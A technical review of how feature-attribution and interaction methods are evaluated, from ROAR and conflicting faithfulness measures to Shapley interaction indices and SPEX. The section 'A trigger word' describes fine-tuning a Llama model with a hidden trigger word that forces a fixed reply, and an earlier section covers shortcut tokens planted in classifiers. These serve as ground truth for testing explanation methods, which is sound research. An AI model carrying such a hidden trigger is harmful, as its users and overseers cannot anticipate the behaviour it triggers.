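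The study also found such comparisons unfair because Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, while plain attention maps are the same for every class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its area under attention masking (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention. So part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining a specific class. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the results may not carry over to stronger models, though low accuracy doesn't make its explanations unfaithful.

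The appearance of the maps was also a poor guide to the deletion results. In a malignant example, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, yet their deletion results differed considerably. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had nearly equal deletion results but gave noticeably different maps for a scan without a lesion.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unnatural inputs is to retrain the network on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the drop had occurred because the altered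 photographs were unfamiliar to the standard network.

Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), applies this to attribution. They compute the scores for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution. They repeated this at several levels of removal, for 18 ways of scoring pixels on three sets of photographs, training five new networks each time.

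The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single unaveraged map. Two related methods did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

However, retraining changes what the test measures, because the final accuracy belongs to a new network that may use features the original network ignored. Suppose hitters always appear with gloves and a classifier relies only on the glove, so a faithful map highlights the glove. Once the gloves are removed, a new network learns to use the hitter and is just as accurate, so the faithful map gets the worst possible result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, and they expect a sudden drop at some level of removal to reveal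 such cases.

ROAR can also fail to distinguish AND from OR when the features aren't redundant. Suppose hitters and gloves each appear in half of the photographs, independently. A network retrained without gloves is at most 75% accurate under either rule. A network retrained without either feature also reaches 75%, by always predicting the more common label, so removing one feature looks as damaging as removing both.

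*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, much as the retrained networks in the ANDOR tests learned from the pattern of masks.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring finished attribution maps usually improved their ROAR results. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant designed to fix some of ROAR's faults. Many of the individual differences were small.

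The likely reason is the shape of the removed areas. A network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing region. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, without using the model to choose the pixels, and retrained the networks. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were randomly scattered and 28% when they formed one random rectangle.

They also prove that a map with no information about the model can score better on ROAR than a faithful one. In their example, the data has two random bits, and the label equals the first. Half of the models rely on the first bit and half on the second, and a faithful map marks the bit that its model relies on. Removing the marked bit therefore removes the information about the label for only half of the models. A map that always marks the first bit removes it for all of them, so it scores better. The example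 is extreme, since a model that relied on the second bit would predict no better than chance, but it isolates the flaw in ROAR, which favours maps that mark the informative parts of the data, whether or not the model uses them.

### When the measures disagree

Removal tests don't only have separate faults. They can also contradict each other about the same explanations. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, which compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs. In their example the model has four yes-or-no features, all present, and the changes are removals of one feature at a time:

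$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\Bigl(\phi_j - \bigl[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus j})\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

The model's score is 20 with all four features. It falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 when the first, second, third or fourth feature disappears. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation selects its two highest-scoring features. The best result in each column is in bold:

| Scores | Selected features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
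|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | First, second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Second, third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Third, fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure, and any two measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the measures can conflict even when no feature ever counts against the answer.

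Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which selection is better only if features interact. If each feature added its own amount to the output, sufficiency would equal the total change minus comprehensiveness, and the two measures would always favour the same selection. Here the first feature accounts for 12 points when the other three are present, but the first and second together produce a score of only 1. When the two measures disagree about a real model, and both remove features in the same way, the disagreement is evidence that the model's features interact.

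The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues argue that finding a single correct measure wouldn't resolve them, because a list of highlighted features doesn't make a definite claim. It could mean that the answer depended on these features or that they were enough to produce it. Anyone choosing a measure is choosing between these claims, and should justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

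Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, computing Shapley values, and naming the factors with the largest values. The notice should explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and help the applicant qualify, so the reference should be someone who narrowly qualified.

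The purpose of an explanation doesn't determine how to treat interactions between features. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice listing the two largest factors names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

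Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one solves the problem in this case but not in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. The first applicant needs to know that one correction is enough, and the second that both are necessary, but a ranked list of reasons can't show this.

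## Attribution for language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a long list of numbers. An attribution method for text therefore scores every number in the list, then combines the scores into one for the token. Some researchers instead attribute outputs to features inside the model.

Text also lacks an obvious baseline. To remove a token, researchers often replace it with a vector of zeros, a padding token or a blank space. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary language models never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Many answers also come after a long generated text, so a word in the prompt can affect the answer through the sentences in between.

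### Rules planted in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution on text classifiers that had learned known rules, including rules about two tokens. They inserted made-up tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments, then trained BERT (an early transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that processes text in order). There were three rules:

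- **Single token:** One planted token decides the label.
- **Token in context:** A planted token decides the label, but only if a second planted token is also in the text. Otherwise the label depends on the ordinary content, so the second token acts as a gate.
- **Ordered pair:** Two planted tokens both appear, and the one that comes first decides the label.

The classifiers followed these rules in at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens, while classifiers trained without them did no better than chance. A method's score is the share of planted tokens that it ranked at the top (first for the single-token rule, in the top two for the others). These are the results for BERT on long film reviews:

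| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

On the simplest rule, Integrated Gradients was near-perfect with one baseline and poor with another. The method of combining an embedding's scores into one score per token mattered just as much. The gradient row uses the length of each token's gradient vector, and averaging the vector's components instead lowered all three results to about 0.4.

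Methods that found a single planted token also sometimes failed when the rule involved two. On the LSTM, input times gradient found the single planted token every time but only 35% of the planted tokens under the token-in-context rule. The gradient did well on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in two-token rules. All these figures come from one training run per model.

The gradient scored 0.87 on BERT, so it usually ranked the gate highly, whereas the gate in the conditional bat classifier scored 0. This may be because a trained classifier is more confident when the planted tokens decide the label. The gate would then change the size of the output even when the ordinary content points to the same label.

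But a perfect score on this test wouldn't reveal the rule. For both two-token rules, the correct answer is a pair of highlighted tokens, which can't show whether one token is a gate or whether the order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores don't reveal a model's logic or the interactions between features.

### Finding the example that settles a rule

Larger language models can infer a rule from examples in the prompt. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which most examples fit two rules and one example fits only the correct rule. For instance, "aa becomes aaaa" and "hh becomes hhhh" fit both doubling the number of letters and adding two letters, but "vvv becomes vvvvv" fits only adding two.

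They describe the deciding example as one that identifies the rule when the model compares it with any other example. In logical terms, the model needs the deciding example AND at least one other. They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on these tasks and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly. They then checked whether the deciding example had the highest attribution score, or one of the two highest.

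Erasing one example at a time generally worked best. The size of the gradient often worked better than Integrated Gradients, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. No method worked reliably across tasks and models.

Ye and colleagues note that erasure has a built-in advantage in this test because the question can't be answered without the deciding example. Removing any one of the other examples changes little, so erasure gives each of them a score near zero. The test doesn't penalize this, even if the model needs at least one of them.

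The models also may not have needed a second example. After fine-tuning, a model may already expect either doubling or adding, and "vvv becomes vvvvv" alone rules out doubling. The model could then be following something closer to a single-feature rule.

### A trigger word

Lee and colleagues included a simpler test in XAI-Units, a benchmark that mostly uses small networks. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to reply with a single fixed Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The training data included ordinary chat prompts followed by the original model's answers, and the same prompts with the trigger word added, followed by the fixed character. They trained a second version more aggressively on the trigger, which cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%.

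A correct attribution for the fixed reply should put everything on the trigger. The table gives the trigger's share of the positive attribution, averaged over 1,000 prompts (100 for Shapley value sampling, which is much slower):

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
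| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

(The paper's definition leaves the trigger out of the total, but an exact 1.000 with no variation makes sense only if the total includes it.)

If the reply depends only on the trigger, the trigger's exact Shapley value is the whole change in output, so Shapley sampling's 0.669 needs another explanation. One possibility is that the method blanks out many tokens at once, and the model may respond unpredictably to a prompt that is mostly spaces, whereas removing one token leaves the prompt nearly normal.

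Lee and colleagues trace problems with Integrated Gradients to the path it follows from the baseline to the input. The path passes through embeddings between a blank and a word, which correspond to no token. The output may also change abruptly somewhere along the path, and a limited number of gradient evaluations can miss the change.

The near-zero scores for the ordinary version are harder to explain. Missed triggers are an unlikely cause, because both versions appear to have given the fixed reply every time the trigger was present. The measure may partly explain the low scores, because it divides the trigger's score by the total for all tokens, including many small scores. If the trigger scored 1 and 200 other tokens scored 0.05 each, the trigger's share would be 1/11, or 0.09, although it scored twenty times as much as any other token. The low shares therefore don't show that the methods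 ranked the trigger low.

The perfect result for removal also applies only to a single-feature rule. If a text contained two trigger words and either was enough alone, removing one token at a time would miss both, because the remaining word would still trigger the rule.

### The missing test of combined features

Language models seem to contain components that combine in different ways. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) identified AND, OR and additive gates among the components that a model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The AND gates almost always received signals from components with different functions.

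No 2026 test appears to plant a known AND, XOR or conditional rule in a language model and grade token attributions against it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models and seven prompts, using removal measures such as deletion and comprehensiveness. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* grades models' reports of which inputs they needed, not token attributions.

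*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) comes closer, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. A model has to avoid the repeated name, so the second "John" should count against answering "John". All the methods it compares showed some of this effect, giving the repeated name less credit than a name in similar sentences without repetition. But the paper states that its comparison has no ground truth, so a larger effect doesn't indicate a better method.

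### Influence through intermediate text

Attribution methods usually explain a long answer by scoring the prompt's direct influence on each generated token and adding up the scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method that also follows influence through the generated text.

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "A shop has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. The shop sells 2 pens. How many pens are left?" The model writes a reasoning step, "3 × 4 = 12", and then the answer, "12 − 2 = 10".

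CAGE first applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring everything that came before it, including earlier generated sentences. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. With some invented scores:

| Sentence to explain | Boxes | Pens per box | Pens sold | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step, raw scores | 3 | 3 | −1 | – |
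| Reasoning step, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Answer, raw scores | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Direct attribution counts only the answer's scores for sentences in the prompt, so it attributes the answer entirely to the sentence about pens sold. CAGE also divides the reasoning step's score of 0.6 among the prompt sentences that the step depends on. The sentences about boxes and pens per box each get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the sentence about pens sold keeps its 0.4.

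Longer chains work the same way. If the matrix $A$ holds the rescaled scores, with one row for each sentence to explain, then $A^2$ gives the influence through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because a sentence can influence only later ones.

Multiplying scores along a path assumes that whatever influenced a reasoning step also influenced everything that used it. If a step restates two facts and the answer uses only one, CAGE still credits both. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because keeping negative scores made the totals unstable.

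CAGE also can't show how sentences combine. Rescaling discards the size of the scores, as it did with degrees of responsibility, so two sentences can each get 0.5 whether a reasoning step needs both or could use either one.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying attribution methods and three datasets. In tests that deleted sentences from the prompt, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. This is consistent evidence that CAGE finds sentences whose removal matters, but the reasoning the models used is unknown.

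The main reported improvement, 40%, comes from a different test, in which Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of mathematics problems. An original sentence counts as covered if its share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would be if the attribution were split equally among the original sentences. This criterion assumes that the model relies about equally on all of them.

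Evenly spread scores also pass this measure easily. With three original sentences and two unrelated ones, an attribution that scored all five equally would give each 0.20. That is within the accepted range of 0.17 to 0.50, so this uninformative attribution would get a perfect result. Equal scores pass whenever the unrelated sentences don't outnumber the original ones. CAGE may therefore score better on this test partly because it spreads credit more widely.

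### Features inside the model

An internal activation often mixes many ideas, so an attribution to it is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the features that matter to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using 32,768 features from one layer of the model. They used SHAP to explain the probe's output, then altered one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

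Across 116 frequently active features, the correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its measured effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural probe. The sign of the score didn't reliably predict whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". Yet SHAP, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for intervening on the model.

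SHAP values for a linear probe are exact, and all three methods give identical scores there, so these results don't show that SHAP misdescribes the probe. The weak correlations may instead mean that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because researchers usually want to explain the language model. The weak correlations are a good reason not to treat an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model.

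They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. In some they added a clause that expressed an opinion, and in others they deleted the only emotional word. They checked how often SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed higher than a randomly chosen feature. The result was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another, simpler reason may be that SHAP gives a feature of a linear probe little credit when the feature's value is near its average. Most of these features are usually at zero, so a feature that a deletion switches off gets a small score. SMERF's maps had a similar problem with boxes missing from the picture.

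Attribution methods for a model's internal components can learn their scores instead of adapting a method designed for inputs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) does this, and it scored attention heads and other components better than Integrated Gradients on all ten tasks in one comparison. Those tasks include grammar and arithmetic, for which no one designed how the model combines its components.

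### Preferences for certain words and positions

An attribution method that differs sharply from the rest can be a warning, though agreement between methods may not be reassuring. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) looked for methods that systematically give certain words or positions higher scores. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. Nothing in the text could predict the label, so they expected the highest-scoring token to fall equally often in each position.

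Attribution methods often spread attribution unevenly across token positions. Position bias measures the departure from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, and was calculated using ten training runs of each model. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient's position bias was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it gave much more attribution to the first tokens. Integrated Gradients had position biases of only 0.11 and 0.16, but on ModernBERT it gave more attribution to full stops than to commas.

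ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons but more word bias in 15 of 18, so the newer model wasn't less biased overall. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the attribution method whose preferred positions differed most from the other methods' also had the strongest position bias. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, so they didn't reveal these biases.

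However, training a network on random labels doesn't guarantee that the correct attribution is even across tokens, because the network still computes its output from the tokens and that output may depend more on the first one. Kamp and colleagues reply that if it did, the methods would all show the same preference. But the gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

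Their second experiment used classifiers that had learned a real task: they recognized statements about cause and effect almost perfectly. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same class, and the dataset included all six orders of those sentences. If one sentence determined the prediction regardless of its position, it would come first, second and last equally often. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. Again, this could be due to the model or the attribution methods.

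### Training a model to handle missing tokens

Madsen and colleagues propose training the model to handle a baseline instead of searching for a better one. They consider an attribution faithful only if its scores predict how changes to the input affect the output and the model was trained on that kind of change.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to fill in the originals. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position". On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of comparable open models, although those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

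This makes removing tokens much more trustworthy, since the model was trained on texts with gaps. The benefit is less certain for Integrated Gradients, which Steerling-8B uses for its token scores. The model was trained on both ends of the path from the mask to the real token, but not on the blends of the two embeddings in between, contrary to Madsen and colleagues' claim that the path consists of states the model was trained on. They also don't test the token scores, since their four interpretability measures all concern the model's internal concepts.

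Just before Steerling-8B outputs a token, it expresses its internal state as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The final step is linear by design, so each contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. But the earlier layers determine which concepts become active, and whether a concept requires two words together can't be determined from its score.

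A valid mask makes it possible to hide the first word, the second or both and get meaningful outputs each time, which is enough to distinguish AND from OR. Masking redundant words one at a time still changes nothing, even with a valid mask.

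## Scores for combinations of features

If someone hides the hitter, then the glove, then both, the model's outputs show whether the effects of the two objects simply add up. Interaction methods turn this comparison into a score for the pair:

$$\Delta = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{hitter only}) - v(\text{glove only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

$\Delta$ is 0 if each object adds a fixed amount, positive if the two objects' joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if the joint effect is less than that sum.

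The same number appears in a rule's multilinear form, its expression as a sum of products. With $x$ for the hitter and $y$ for the glove, the coefficient of $xy$ is $\Delta$:

| Rule | Sum of products | Hitter | Glove | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $xy$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | $x + y - xy$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Plain average | $x/2 + y/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| XOR | $x + y - 2xy$ | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Shapley values gave both objects 1/2 under the first three rules, but here the pair term alone separates all four.

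The conditional bat classifier, with $g$ for the hitter, $a$ for the glove and $b$ for the bat, becomes

$$ga + b - gb$$

The hitter still has no term of its own, but it appears in both pair terms, which have opposite signs. This pattern shows that it is the gate, even though its Shapley value is 0.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) restates a result from game theory that any rule on present-or-absent features can be written as a sum of coefficients, one for each combination of the features present. A complete list of coefficients therefore loses no information. But for $n$ features the list has $2^n$ entries, as many as a table of the model's outputs, so it is a useful summary only if most entries are zero or the larger combinations can be left out.

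### How the methods treat larger combinations

Most methods stop at pairs or triples, and then have to decide what to do with the effects of anything larger. Three of the main ones extend Shapley values:

- **The Shapley interaction index** treats the pair as a single merged feature, places it at random among the others, and averages $\Delta$ given the features that came earlier. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values.
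- **Shapley-Taylor**, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, gives a single feature only the change it makes when added to the baseline by itself. For a pair, it orders all the features at random and averages $\Delta$ given those that precede both members. Effects of larger combinations go entirely to the pairs.
- **Faith-Shap** chooses the single and pair scores whose sums best match the model's output over all combinations of features, using the same weights that produce ordinary Shapley values.

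The scores from the last two sum to the change in output. Those from the Shapley interaction index generally don't, because the scores for single features already add up to the whole change. For AND, each feature scores 1/2 and the pair scores 1, which makes 2, but the output changes by only 1.

For two features, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both return the coefficients in the table above. They part ways with three. Consider a rule that needs all three features, a rule that needs at least two of them, and their plain average. With all three present, and scores only for single features and pairs, the results are:

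| Rule | Shapley interaction index (feature, pair) | Shapley-Taylor (feature, pair) | Faith-Shap (feature, pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |
| At least two | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| Plain average | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |

Scores for combinations of features can therefore fail to distinguish different rules, just as scores for single features can. Shapley-Taylor doesn't distinguish "all three" from "at least two", and the other two methods don't distinguish "at least two" from an average. The missing term is the product of all three features, which has coefficient 1 for "all three" and −2 for "at least two".

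The methods can even disagree about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues imagine a team of 11 people in which anyone working alone produces nothing. In groups of two or more, each person adds 1 and each pair takes away 0.1 through friction. For the full team, the pair score is −0.091 under Faith-Shap, 0.1 under Shapley-Taylor and 0 under the Shapley interaction index. Tsai and colleagues consider the negative score right because of the friction. Shapley-Taylor gives a positive score because it assigns each person 0, their output when working alone, and divides the team's output of 5.5 among its 55 pairs.

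Sarpong and Commey describe a gradient-based version, Integrated Hessians, which scores pairs of features by adding up second derivatives along a path. It doesn't apply to networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, x)$, because these networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

### Scoring a whole group

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, object to using $\Delta$ as an attribution. In a review containing "bad" and "awful", each word makes the predicted sentiment more negative, but the second adds little to the first. $\Delta$ is therefore positive for the pair, and readers may think the two words together express approval.

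Their method, Archipelago, instead scores a group by inserting only that group into the baseline:

$$\phi(I) = v(I) - v(\varnothing)$$

It finds the groups by computing $\Delta$ for every pair, once with all the other features present and once with all of them at the baseline. It squares the results, keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that overlap. On film reviews, the highest and lowest phrase scores correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor. This correlation is evidence of plausibility, since people rated the phrases and not the model's reasoning.

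Archipelago makes it harder to tell rules apart. The hitter and the glove together raise the output from 0 to 1 under both AND and OR, so the group scores 1 either way, and squaring $\Delta$ removes the sign that distinguished the two rules. Under the conditional rule, the hitter-glove and hitter-bat pairs overlap, so they merge into one group of three with a score of 1, which doesn't show which feature is the gate.

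Archipelago is good at finding large ANDs, at least in its developers' tests. On functions of 40 features that included ANDs of 20 features, it ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair, while the competing methods were close to chance. However, Tsang and colleagues chose those functions to suit the two settings their method uses, and nearly every method ranked the pairs perfectly on a sum of simple products.

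### The cost, and long inputs

A text of 15 words has 105 pairs of words and 32,768 combinations in all. Exact scores generally require the model's output for every combination, so these methods sample combinations, as SHAP does. Tsai and colleagues compared how many model evaluations each method needed to estimate the pair scores for such texts to the same accuracy. Faith-Shap needed about 890, Shapley-Taylor 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960.

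*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) presents a common estimator for these indices. Its scores mean whatever the chosen index means, because the method doesn't introduce another way of dividing the effects. It rewrites each index so that a single model evaluation can update every score. In the paper's tests on 14-word reviews, SHAP-IQ worked better than the usual sampling methods for Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index, but fitting a regression worked better for Faith-Shap.

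These methods are impractical for long prompts. A 100-word prompt has about 79 million combinations of up to five words, which is too many to list.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It uses the Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs to write the output as a sum of terms. Each term changes sign depending on whether the number of masked words in a particular group is even or odd. If only a few terms are large, well-chosen masks can reveal them without a search through every group. SPEX takes its masks from an error-correcting code, which is normally used to find the bits in a message that were flipped by noise. The terms it finds can then be converted into any of the indices above.

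The method needs about 20,000 model evaluations to score combinations of up to five features when the input has 100 features, and it works for inputs of around 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues measured how well the resulting formula predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs. On long inputs, its predictions were up to 20% better than those of single-feature methods.

Their examples are suggestive, though nobody knows what rule the models were following. For one question that required combining facts from a 128-sentence text, the top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In another example, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers 92% of the time to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SHAP attributed the errors mostly to the two occurrences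 of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which fits the idea that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of model evaluations by a factor of about ten. It relies on the observation that interactions among many words in language models tend to come with interactions among fewer of those words. If three words matter together, for example, pairs of them usually matter too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, trains the trees to predict the model's output, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of a linear model with single-feature scores. Explaining a 256-word review still took between about 4,000 and 16,000 model evaluations.

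XOR is a hard case for this shortcut. In the even-or-odd representation, it has a large pair term but no single terms to lead the trees to the pair. A tree splits on one feature at a time, and neither feature helps by itself. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do worse when large interactions come without smaller ones. The conditional rule is an intermediate case, because the glove and the bat have single terms but the gate doesn't.

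The random masks also hide about half of the input, so the reported gains are subject to the usual doubts about unnatural inputs.

### Labelling how a feature acts

A user may not want a list of interactions at all, only to know what each feature was doing in one prediction. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives each feature one of six labels. The method compares the input with background examples from the training data, and computes three averages for each feature:

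- its effect alone, when added to a background example
- its effect in context, which is the drop in output when its value in the input is replaced by a background value
- the effect of all the other features without it

A feature is *inactive* if its effect is negligible both alone and in context, and *standalone* if the two effects are about equal. It is *reversed* if they have opposite signs and *amplified* if the effect in context is larger. If the effect in context is smaller, the feature is *redundant* when the other features reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and *gated* otherwise. By default, "negligible" means less than a tenth of the output's standard deviation over the background examples. The method repeats the labelling on 300 resamples of the background examples and reports the most common label.

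Here is what the hitter gets when the photograph contains a hitter and a glove and the only background example is an empty scene:

| Rule | Hitter alone | Hitter in context | Glove without hitter | Label for the hitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | Amplified |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | Redundant |
| Plain average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Standalone |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 1 | Reversed |

Each of the four rules gets a different label, in words a person can use. The "gated" label needs a richer background. If the rule is AND and the photograph has a hitter but no glove, the hitter has no effect in this photograph but would have mattered in some background scenes.

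Oh's method works less well on the conditional rule. With the hitter, glove and bat all present, it labels the glove amplified and the bat redundant, but it labels the hitter inactive, because neither adding the hitter to an empty scene nor removing it from the photograph changes the output. A background of all eight combinations gives the same labels. The method also reports the average size of the interaction regardless of sign. With that background, the average would be 1/4 for the hitter, so it reflects the hitter's role as a gate even though the label does not.

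Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks trained on data from known rules. They matched the labels computed from the true rule in 95% of cases. That shows the labels survive the imperfections of training, but not that they are right, since the same procedure produced both sets. A harder test compared them with mechanisms defined from the rules themselves:

| True mechanism | Error rate |
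|---|---|
| Reversed | 0% |
| Amplified | 2% |
| Standalone | 3% |
| Gated | 24% |
| Redundant | 26% |

Overall, 12% to 14% of the labels were wrong, depending on the type of model. The test for gating covered features that are switched off by another feature, but not the feature that switches them off, so it would have missed the problem with the hitter.

Pair scores did much worse when Oh used only their signs and sizes along with the feature's own score. About half of the labels were right, and redundant features were never separated from gated ones. Oh illustrates why with a background in which each feature is on half the time. The pair score is then −0.25 both for OR with both features on and for AND with only one on.

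But the other scores in the list do differ between these two cases. The second feature's own score is positive in the OR case and negative in the AND case. When Oh applied the labelling rules to Shapley interaction scores, including the scores of the remaining features, 84% to 91% of the labels were right, about the same as with the new measurements. The advance, as Oh acknowledges, is in the labelling rules, which can use existing interaction scores.

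The labels also distinguish cases to which SHAP gives similar scores. On four real datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of SHAP values within 10% of each other had different labels. In a random forest that predicts medical charges, smoking by itself raised the prediction a lot. Its interaction with other features added about $7,200 on average for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 for other smokers.

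With $m$ background examples and $n$ features, the method needs about $3mn + m$ model evaluations, or 6,100 for 100 examples and 20 features. It took between 1.4 and 15 times as long as a standard version of SHAP. Finding which features interact takes additional time. For eight features, this took about as long as computing general-purpose Shapley interaction scores and identified interacting pairs slightly less accurately. For tree models, an exact algorithm for interaction scores was 10 to 100 times faster.

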